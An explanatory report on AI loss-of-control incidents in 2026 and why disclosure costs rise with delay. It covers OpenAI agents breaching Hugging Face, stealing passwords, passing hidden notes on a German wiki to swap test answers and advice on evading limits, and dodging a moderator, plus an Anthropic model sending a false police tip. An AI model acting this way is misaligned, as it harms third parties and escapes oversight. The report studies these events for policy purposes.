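# Why the cost of disclosing a loss of control over an AI model rises with delay, and how to design against it

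## What a loss of control is, and what disclosing one involves

A loss of control occurs when an AI model acts outside the limits its developer set, and the developer either did not intend this or cannot promptly stop it. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. During 2026, several developers learned that their models had reached websites, accounts and servers belonging to third parties, usually during a test and sometimes months before anyone at the company noticed. Each developer then had to decide whom to tell, how much to say and how soon. Waiting is appealing because the facts are unclear at first and the news is embarrassing, but it also tends to make the eventual disclosure more damaging to the developer. Regulators of cartels, data breaches and medicines have dealt with this pattern for decades.

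### What counts as a loss of control

Researchers have not agreed on what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions in the AI literature and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey, uses the term only for systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that humans are losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could be temporary.

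Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to halt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. The incidents that developers made public in 2026 look like deviations on this scale. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition encourages false alarms, which is a reasonable concern when forecasting catastrophes. But a definition that requires proof of severity would delay disclosure, because nobody knows on the first day how far an incident has spread.

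The broad definition does not require an escape. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the testers had deliberately left internet access on, so the model had nothing to break out of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model still went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The words "promptly stop" also matter, because a developer can detect a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent found a way out of its test environment. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff halted the training run only two and a half hours later, according to press reports gathered by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

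The definition also leaves out the model's motives, which are much disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see the year's incidents as a crisis in how models acquire their aims. The cause does affect how to respond to the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental cases and escalating measures for a system that works against human control. But the owner of a breached server must change the same passwords in either case.

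### Why incidents happen before release

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent, roughly, as a system that can plan and carry out a task of many steps, using tools, with little human intervention. A chatbot that goes wrong produces a bad answer, but an agent may already have run a program, filled in a form or logged in to somebody's account.

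Developers therefore run agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as isolated virtual computers that limit the programs a model may run and can keep it from accessing anything outside the test. The isolation is often incomplete. Agents need software to do their work, and OpenAI let its sandboxes connect to an internal service that supplied it. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says such a connection meant the environment was never truly sealed.

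A safety evaluation tests what a model can do and what harm could follow. Developers run these tests before release to learn which safeguards the product will need. A common format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's technical report on the summer's events says the company ran such tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, because the filters would hide the model's real ability. So a new model often faces its hardest hacking tasks when it has the fewest restraints, before any customer has used it.

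Some models never reach customers. Developers train internal prototypes for research, and one of them was mainly responsible for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that prototype. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, which makes it hard for a victim to guess where an attack came from. Supervision inside the company can also be limited. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that staff did not monitor by default. A reporting rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not cover incidents involving internal models.

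### Four dates

How long a company waited depends on which dates you compare: when the incident happened, when someone noticed it, when managers understood it, and when the company told outsiders.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, alerted the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detection. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. The company can fairly be asked about the other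 nine, but even if it had alerted the police immediately on discovering the tip, they would have heard more than two months after it was sent.

The date on which managers understood what was happening is the easiest to overlook. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet against the rules in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand that this was going on. The company could be said to have noticed in either month. The difference matters wherever a law sets a deadline, because some event has to start the clock, and laws often choose the company's "awareness". Counting one engineer's puzzlement over a log file as awareness starts the clock before anyone can judge what happened, but if only a briefing to senior managers counts, a company can postpone the deadline by delaying the briefing.

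### Failing to notice, and concealing

Concealment means knowingly withholding an incident from someone who is entitled to know about it. A developer that has not noticed an incident is not concealing it, although the victim is just as exposed.

Anthropic's searches in the summer of 2026 show that a company can be unaware of a loss of control for months. In July the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluation group, staff found a fourth intrusion, dating from January, in a batch of records the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Live monitoring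 might have brought the January intrusion to light that month, but a heavier fine for silence would not have, since nobody at the company knew about it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect losses of control has fallen behind the models' capabilities.

In concealment, someone knows about the loss of control and has a reason to withhold it, so the remedies change incentives by penalizing withholding, protecting employees who speak up, and treating a company more leniently if it comes forward. These remedies can backfire on their own. If the law punishes only knowing silence, a developer does best by not looking very hard, so lawmakers who want early disclosure have to require developers to look for losses of control as well as report them. A third kind of failure, between failing to detect a loss of control and concealing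 it, occurs when an employee notices something but the report doesn't reach senior staff. Fixing this requires a named person whom staff must call and who has the authority to stop a test. More monitoring won't fix it, and neither will fines for lying.

### Who hears the news

Disclosure means telling someone outside the company, and a developer can be prompt with one audience while keeping another in the dark.

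The victim can act on the news fastest, by replacing stolen passwords, searching its records and warning its users. The Philadelphia police did not know that anything had happened until Anthropic told them; they then found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had also detected nothing, and the company was still trying to reach the third when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Notifying victims is not always possible, and OpenAI said it could not notify the ChatGPT users whose images, 53 in all, its agents had posted on outside websites, according to a TechCrunch report that Parekh relays. Makers of flawed software belong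 with the victims here, because a vendor that learns of a security flaw can fix it for every customer.

A regulator can compare reports that rival companies would not share with each other, and can warn people whom no single developer would think to call. It needs a reporting channel to do this, but the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Conference's definition of an AI incident covers only events with harmful consequences, so a country that copied it into a reporting law would need a separate provision for near misses. Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty in the United States to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Officials may still hear about incidents informally. For example,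 Anthropic briefed the White House on cases involving government websites and notified each agency, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

News of a loss of control gives other developers a reason to check their own records. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. That announcement led Anthropic to begin its own review on 23 July and stop all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified its own three intrusions, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. This is only one case, but it is strong evidence that early news is useful to others besides the victim. Developers also want more technical detail than anyone else. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for it within days of the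 announcement.

The public includes customers deciding whether to trust a product, voters deciding whether to support a law, and researchers who can check a company's account. It has a weaker claim to detail, because publishing details can hurt victims. In October Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But several experts told Booth that what OpenAI first released contained too little detail for them to judge how severe the Hugging Face breach was.

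### What silence costs other people

While a developer stays silent, a victim that has not noticed the intrusion keeps using passwords that a model has copied, and other companies keep running tests with the same fault. Evidence is also lost as staff forget, systems overwrite their logs, and routine repairs destroy traces. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt a damaged server in July, the rebuild erased the board where agents had been leaving each other messages, though OpenAI says the engineers had preserved the old storage first. A victim that does not know about the intrusion has no reason to take the same care. Most of these losses fall on people other than the developer, which is a good reason not to leave the timing of disclosure entirely to the developer's judgement.

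Quick disclosures can be incomplete. Anthropic attributes the gap in its first search partly to its wish to disclose quickly, and OpenAI had to add to its first statement within a week. To allow for this, some reporting systems accept a marker, a short first notice that records when the reporter came forward and holds its place in line while it gathers the facts.

The number of episodes is another difficulty. Sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that by late September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

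No company can telephone a regulator about each of tens of thousands of episodes, so a reporting rule has to sort them as well as hurry them. Whether the subject is an AI model, a price-fixing cartel or a faulty medicine, the same questions help in judging such a rule:

1. Whom must the company tell?
2. What is the trigger: suspicion, awareness or confirmed harm?
3. What does an early reporter gain? It may be leniency, a reduced or cancelled penalty for a wrongdoer that reports itself, or a safe harbour, a rule stating in advance which conduct the authorities will not penalise.
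4. What does a late reporter lose, and how likely is it that the incident would have come out some other way?
5. Did the rule work, in the sense that people reported sooner or more often than they otherwise would have?

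## Why disclosure costs more the longer a developer waits

A developer that waits a month to report a loss of control has to explain the delay as well as the incident. It also has more to answer for, partly because harm continued in the meantime and partly because of what the company and its staff said and did while they kept the incident quiet.

### What grows with time

An unwarned victim's losses keep growing, and a court may later make the developer pay for them. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) finds a similar pattern in a model of polluting firms, where those that report a violation always clean up and those that hide one clean up only if the authorities catch them. A developer has even less chance of cleaning up secretly, because much of the damage is on other people's computers and it can hardly ask the owners to change every password without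 saying why.

Lateness can also carry its own penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give American examples in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment, on top of any penalty for the release. Under federal sentencing guidelines, organisations that do not report their offences fare worse than those that do.

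While a company delays disclosure, it keeps publishing safety reports, answering customers' security questionnaires and briefing officials. Someone may have written "our test environments are isolated from the internet" in good faith, but once the company knows this is false, leaving it on the website is misleading and repeating it to a customer is a lie. Publicly traded companies face a further risk because American securities law can penalise forecasts that managers do not offer in good faith, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) point out in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. A late disclosure invites people to review everything the company said after it learned of the loss of control.

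Delay also puts individuals at risk. On the first day nobody has done anything wrong by staying silent, but after a month there are people who read the incident report, sat in the meeting and advised waiting. They may lose their jobs, and prosecutors can charge them personally, as happened to Uber's security chief after a data breach in 2016. The company often asks these same people whether to disclose, and their interests can conflict with its own, because disclosure may cost shareholders less than further delay but still end the career of the person who recommends it.

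Finally, staying silent takes some effort. An employee may have to answer a customer's direct question, or someone may have to decide whether to let a batch of logs be deleted on schedule. Lying to investigators or destroying evidence can be a crime even if the original incident was an accident that nobody would have prosecuted. Kaplow and Shavell mention hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. A driver who did not cause the collision can still commit an offence by leaving.

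Almost none of these costs shrink with time, but they rise unevenly. Harm to the victim may stop early if the developer has halted the model, while the cost of false statements jumps on particular dates, such as the day of a product launch or a legislative hearing.

### The trap

The rising cost of disclosure pushes a developer to disclose promptly at first, but once the developer has delayed, it can encourage further delay, as a little algebra shows.

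Suppose that disclosing an incident costs the developer an amount D, made up of fines, compensation and lost business. If the developer says nothing, the incident may still come out, because a victim traces the intrusion or an employee talks to a reporter. Call the chance of this q, the detection probability. In that case the developer pays D anyway, plus an extra penalty K for having hidden it. On average, then, silence costs

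q(D + K).

A developer that looks only at money discloses if D is smaller than this. Now suppose it waits, and the delay adds X to D. Disclosing costs the full X more. Silence costs only qX more, because the developer pays the X only if the incident comes out. Compared with silence, disclosure has therefore become dearer by

X − qX = (1 − q)X.

Unless detection is certain, each delay makes the next one more attractive.

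The following figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Disclosure on day 0 costs 10, of which 6 is a fine and 4 is lost business. The extra penalty for hiding the incident is 25, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the incident is discovered. By day 30, further harm has added 20 to the cost.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
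| Day 0, q = 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 × (10 + 25) = 10.5 | Disclose |
| Day 30, q = 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 × (30 + 25) = 16.5 | Stay silent |
| Day 30, q = 0.6 | 30 | 0.6 × (30 + 25) = 33 | Disclose |

Disclosure costs 0.5 less than silence on day 0 but 13.5 more on day 30. That change of 14 is (1 − q)X, or 0.7 × 20. If the harm builds up evenly over the month, silence becomes cheaper early on the second day. This happens so soon only because disclosure's advantage on day 0 is so small. With a K of 50 instead of 25, silence would take a little over 17 days to become cheaper.

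As the last row shows, disclosure is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery, q, is above D/(D + K), which is 29 per cent on day 0 and 55 per cent on day 30. A chance of discovery that would make the developer report on day 0 may therefore be too low to do so a month later. In practice q changes too. It falls as systems overwrite their logs, and rises as more employees learn the secret or other companies start searching their own records. In a cartel it can rise suddenly, because any member may confess.

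The model simplifies by treating the developer as one person who knows all the numbers, cares only about the average outcome, and obeys the law only when breaking it would be more expensive. Real companies contain people with consciences, and a company that fears one ruinous scandal more than a steady expense will disclose more readily than the table suggests. The model also counts only the costs the developer will bear, so it leaves out victims' uncompensated losses.

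The simplification that most favours the argument is that no further harm occurs after the developer makes its choice. If it stays silent on day 30, the victim's losses will probably keep growing, and the developer may have to pay for those too if the incident comes out. Regulators and juries may also punish a year of concealment more severely than a month of it. Both effects raise the cost of silence but not of disclosure, which weakens the trap. In the example, though, these extra costs would have to reach 45 before silence on day 30 cost as much as disclosure, because the developer has only a 30 per cent chance of being found out and having to pay them.

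### Penalties that rise with delay

Lawmakers who want prompt reports naturally think of charging more for late ones. Whether this works depends on when the developer does its sums.

A developer that looks a month ahead on day 0 knows that if it waits until day 30, its cheapest option will then be silence, at an average cost of 16.5. Reporting at once costs 10, so it saves 6.5, compared with the 0.5 that a short-sighted comparison gives. Adding a lateness fine of 10 for any incident that the authorities have not heard about by day 30, however they eventually hear, raises the cost of waiting to 19.5 and the saving from reporting at once to 9.5.

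For a developer that has already reached day 30, the same fine raises the cost of disclosure from 30 to 40, but the average cost of silence only from 16.5 to 19.5. Silence was already cheaper by 13.5, and the fine widens that gap to 20.5. The fine would have led this developer to disclose if it had applied a month earlier, but at day 30 it strengthens the incentive to stay silent.

A developer that looked ahead would avoid that position, but the dilemma still matters because companies end up there without any calculation, as Anthropic did when it missed the January intrusion until August. A law can be fair to such companies by starting the lateness fine only when they become aware of the incident, but the harm has been building since the day of the intrusion. A developer that discovers an old incident therefore faces a large D on the day it finds out, before it has concealed anything, and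 that is probably when it is most tempted to start.

One solution is to increase K, the penalty that applies only to hidden incidents, and penalize late reporters only lightly. In this model, a higher K never discourages disclosure. In practice, though, authorities have to prove that the company knew, and no fine can exceed what the company can pay. Late reporting must also have some consequences, or nobody would hurry. In the example, the total cost of a day-30 report would have to be above 10 to discourage waiting and below 16.5 to keep disclosure worthwhile. That narrow range is hard to hit, especially since 20 of the 30 is harm to other people, which a regulator should not forgive.

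Soon after the Hugging Face breach, Buie-Moltz interviewed Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Laseter thought the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compared the problem with product recalls, where a manufacturer may know about a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Parker wants firms to have reasons to come forward and to face credible consequences if they do not. The two views are compatible as long as firms are punished for staying silent and not for reporting.

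*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, calls for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents as well as an anonymised, voluntary database. The database would spare developers the fear of punishment for small incidents, but D is largest for severe ones, so developers have the most reason to keep delaying their disclosure.

### How large a discount a confession should earn

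Kaplow and Shavell worked out how large a fine an authority should set for people who confess. In their model, people decide whether to do something harmful, and the authority examines a fraction p of the population and fines anyone it finds responsible an amount s. They then let people confess and pay a smaller fine, r. A person who has done the harm will confess if r is no greater than ps, the larger fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

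The authority should therefore set r equal to ps. If the fine is $100,000 and one offender in ten gets caught, a confession should cost $10,000. This lower penalty does not make the harmful act more tempting, because anyone considering it already faced an average fine of $10,000. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess. People who dislike risk also gain, since they pay a small, certain sum instead of risking a large one.

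The trap above is the same comparison, with D in place of r and D + K in place of s. Kaplow and Shavell add a rule for how the discount should change as evidence accumulates. Their discount is s(1 − p), which is large while the authorities know little and small once they are close to an answer. Someone who confesses just after a crime, when the police have almost nothing, should therefore get a much bigger reduction than someone who confesses when the police already have substantial evidence.

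This is a better reason to treat late reporters less kindly than a wish to punish delay. As an investigation closes in, staying silent becomes riskier, so the authority can offer a smaller discount on the penalty and still get a confession. On this reasoning, once a company is already late, there is little case for shrinking the discount with time alone while nobody is investigating. Doing so would deter companies from confessing when no new evidence has made silence riskier.

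The value of a confession also depends on the kind of enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish examining people for wrongdoing from investigating a known offence to find out who did it. One confession ends an investigation, but an examiner who hears one still has everyone else to check. AI incidents can lead to either. A company that has found signs of an intruder wants to know whose model it was, and the developer responsible can answer that with a phone call. If no victim has noticed anything, a regulator can only ask each developer to search its records, and it learns little about the others from one honest answer.

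In Kaplow and Shavell's model, everyone who does harm confesses, but in reality not everyone does. They suggest three explanations. The discount for confessing may be too small, and they thought in 1994 that it often was. People may underestimate the penalty or their chance of incurring it, or not realise that they have done anything reportable. Some people also know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. All three could apply to an AI developer, which may hold the only records of what its model did.

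A more awkward difference is that the authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model decides everything a confessor loses, while an AI regulator decides only the fine. Customers decide how much business the developer loses, and they may not be more lenient because it confessed.

### How outsiders read silence

Even without a regulator, customers and investors might discourage concealment by assuming the worst about companies that say nothing. The economist Sanford Grossman made this argument in 1980, and Milgrom modelled it as a sales pitch in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In the model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and may withhold some, but may not lie. The buyer can tell when he is withholding something and assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

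The buyer's suspicion is reasonable. Suppose ten developers are each known to have had one incident, one at each severity from 1 to 10. If outsiders assume that a silent developer had an average incident, at 5.5, then those with incidents from 1 to 5 gain by disclosing. The average among the silent developers is now 8, so those at 6 and 7 gain by disclosing too. The average rises to 9 and the developer at 8 discloses, then the one at 9. Only the developer with the worst incident is still silent, so outsiders can infer how severe its incident was.

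This argument depends on outsiders knowing that there is something to reveal. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without harming the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether the managers have any news. A firm with bad news then keeps quiet and blends in with firms that have nothing to report, as Hummel and colleagues describe.

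Another invented example shows how much a developer can save by staying silent. Suppose outsiders believe that one developer in ten is hiding an incident that would cost it $30 million in business. If all ten stay silent, outsiders can't tell which one had the incident, so the most they can reasonably do is mark each developer down by $3 million. The developer with the incident then loses $3 million instead of $30 million, while the other nine lose $3 million each despite having nothing to disclose.

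Hummel and colleagues also show that disclosure depends on what managers want. Managers who care only about a high share price disclose moderately bad news and withhold the worst. Managers whose interests are closer to those of investors reveal extreme news and withhold moderate news. The first case agrees with the cost model, in which a larger D favours silence. With the day-0 figures, the developer would report any incident costing up to about 10.7 and hide anything bigger. This is bad for the public, which would hear about the small incidents and could easily conclude that there were no large ones.

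Real audiences seem to be more trusting than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they knew when silence would help them. The public gets very little such feedback on AI incidents, because it never learns about the ones that developers successfully conceal.

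However, outsiders can become harder to fool. Once a developer says that it searches its test records for intrusions, people can ask what it found. A law that required regular searches and a signed statement of the results would go further, because outsiders could no longer mistake a developer that had found an incident for one that had not looked. The developer would have to report the incident or sign a false statement.

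### Attachment to an earlier decision

A delay might also lead to further delay because of what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 students played a financial officer. Some first chose which of a company's two divisions should receive $10 million, while the others learned that a colleague had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave the most to the division chosen earlier when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

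If that were a general rule, a manager who had decided to keep an incident quiet would become more committed to the decision as it went wrong. Later studies support only part of it. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment closely with 400 people recruited online. Participants again gave more money to a division they had picked themselves. But they gave less to a division that had done badly, whoever had picked it, and bad results did not strengthen the effect of having picked it. Participants who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.4 million on average, against $7.0 million from those who had inherited one. When the division had done well, the averages were $11.5 million and $9.0 million.

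Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. A 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's work.

People seem somewhat attached to their own decisions, but the evidence that failure makes them more committed is weak. The attachment is still a reason to have someone other than the person who first chose silence review that choice. These experiments used imaginary money, and nobody in them had anything to hide. A manager who might lose a job over a late disclosure has a much plainer motive to keep delaying, even without any psychological bias.

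### Good reasons to wait

Some delay is justified. On the first day, a developer may have only a strange log entry that could come from a model breaking into a server or from a fault in the test. Telling a company that an AI has attacked it sets off an expensive response, and people who receive false alarms learn to ignore the next warning. A hasty statement may also be wrong, adding to the false statements the developer has made. Yet uncertainty more often justifies sending a marker than sending nothing.

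A developer also has good reason to wait while a repair is under way. If a model got out through a flaw in widely used software, announcing the flaw before the vendor has fixed it exposes everyone else who runs the program. Security researchers commonly tell the vendor privately and publish once a fix is available or an agreed period has run out. Technical details can remain dangerous for longer, since an account of how a model got past its restrictions may help an attacker or another model do the same.

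These reasons can justify keeping something from the public for a time, but they rarely justify keeping it from the victim, the vendor or a regulator that can hold the news securely. A developer that waits in good faith should also be able to write down, when it starts waiting, which event will end the wait. That could be the release of a fix, but not "until we understand the situation better", which has no clear end point.

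Even a justified delay can make silence cheaper than disclosure. In the invented example, suppose that publishing on day 0, before a fix exists, would invite copycat attacks that cost the developer another 5, for a total of 15. Waiting three days for the fix avoids those attacks, but the original harm grows by 2, so publishing on day 3 costs 12. The developer was right to wait. But on day 3 silence costs only 0.3 × (12 + 25), or 11.1, so a developer that fully intended to publish now finds it slightly cheaper not to. If it had told the victim and the vendor privately on day 0, the victim could have stopped the harm before it grew, and the developer could no longer have counted on the incident staying secret.

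## OpenAI, the Hugging Face breach and the wiki posts

OpenAI had two losses of control to disclose in the summer of 2026. It announced the first, an intrusion into Hugging Face, one day after linking the intrusion to its own models. In the second, its agents posted thousands of notes to one another on a little-used German wiki, and OpenAI said nothing publicly until outside researchers found the notes and Reuters reported them in September. The comparison is imperfect because the first incident was much more serious. But the same company was dealing with both within a few weeks, and Hugging Face already knew about the attack, whereas hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the wiki.

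### The breach, day by day

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The rest come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company posted before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other notes on an internal server and reach the internet | One team sees some of this |
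| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under heavy use by agents | Responders find signs of administrator-level control and take it offline |
| 6–7 July | Hacking tests restart | OpenAI reports a flaw to the maker of the server's software |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
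| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion and told law enforcement | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents take over more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
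| 21 July | News of OpenAI's role becomes public | OpenAI publishes a statement |

The agents were looking for the answers to a test. By 13 July they had run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing where the attack had come from. When it gave commercial AI models the log of more than 17,000 actions to analyse, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on the company's own machines. On 16 July Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work much like passwords, and said it did not know which model had driven the attack.

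OpenAI's staff worked out the connection four days later. They found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI soon. In the earlier cost model, the detection probability was close to 1, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

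### When OpenAI knew

The date when OpenAI knew depends on which fact is meant. The best-supported date for when it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face is 20 July. OpenAI's message of 17 July fits this date because it asked about the company's customer data, and a company that suspected its own models would have had more urgent questions.

California and OpenAI disagree about how the company learned of its loss of control. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November, OpenAI claims that it learned of this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, its monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and it then contacted Hugging Face. Each account is partly right. The alarm was about agents misbehaving on OpenAI's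 own servers, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Without Hugging Face's public statement and its answers on 20 July, OpenAI might have treated the alarm as another internal problem, as it had on 27 June and 5 July.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July made this harder to see. After describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. In the next paragraph, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but a reader could still easily think that OpenAI had caught the intrusion while it was happening.

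OpenAI knew much earlier that its agents were getting around their restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes its headline from the alert of 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. This was a bad decision, but it doesn't look like concealment. The test was supposed to involve hacking, so the staff may not have found the agents' hacking unusual. OpenAI now accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

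In a less noticed incident on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six Hugging Face users' access tokens, already exposed on the internet, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July breach, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into the company. An OpenAI team saw some forbidden internet access at around that time, though perhaps not this incident. If anyone had noticed it and told Hugging Face, the two companies would at least have been in contact about stray agents before July.

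These dates show how much the choice of reporting trigger matters. A duty to report on suspicion might have begun on 27 June, while a duty to report confirmed harm to an outsider would have begun on 20 July. The breach took place in the 23 days between them. However, a report on 27 June would have described agents moving through OpenAI's own network, and a regulator might reasonably have filed it without taking action. The report might have been most useful inside the company, because someone would have had to write down what was happening and explain why the test was still running.

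OpenAI acted quickly where it had a routine to follow. On 6 July, one day after finding the compromised server, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams often report flaws to vendors and know whom to contact. They had no such routine for agents that passed notes to each other, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### The wiki posts

DSEWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, though few people still did by 2026. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises what happened there. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed them and cleaned up. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began making backup copies with names that started with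 ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The agents posted about 18,000 messages in total, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). They used the messages to swap answers to test questions and advice on getting around the limits OpenAI had set.

A small group of researchers found the posts in late August. Among them were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. The Hugging Face breach had prompted them to start searching the internet for stray AI agents. They shared their findings with Reuters, which published its story on 4 September. The Jerusalem Post also ran the story, as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. About half of the agents had used names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The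 researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode, which was evidence that the company knew about it.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki posts weeks earlier and kept them quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. Willison called that denial specific and quite narrow, and it leaves open whether executives knew and whether anyone other than a lawyer objected.

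Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI did not say in its public response what it had known about the wiki or when. Willison presumes that the posts stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody at the company knew about the posts in June. But they could also have stopped because a training run ended, and the agents came back nine days later, so the stop is weak evidence that anyone knew by then. "Weeks" before 4 September suggests July or August.

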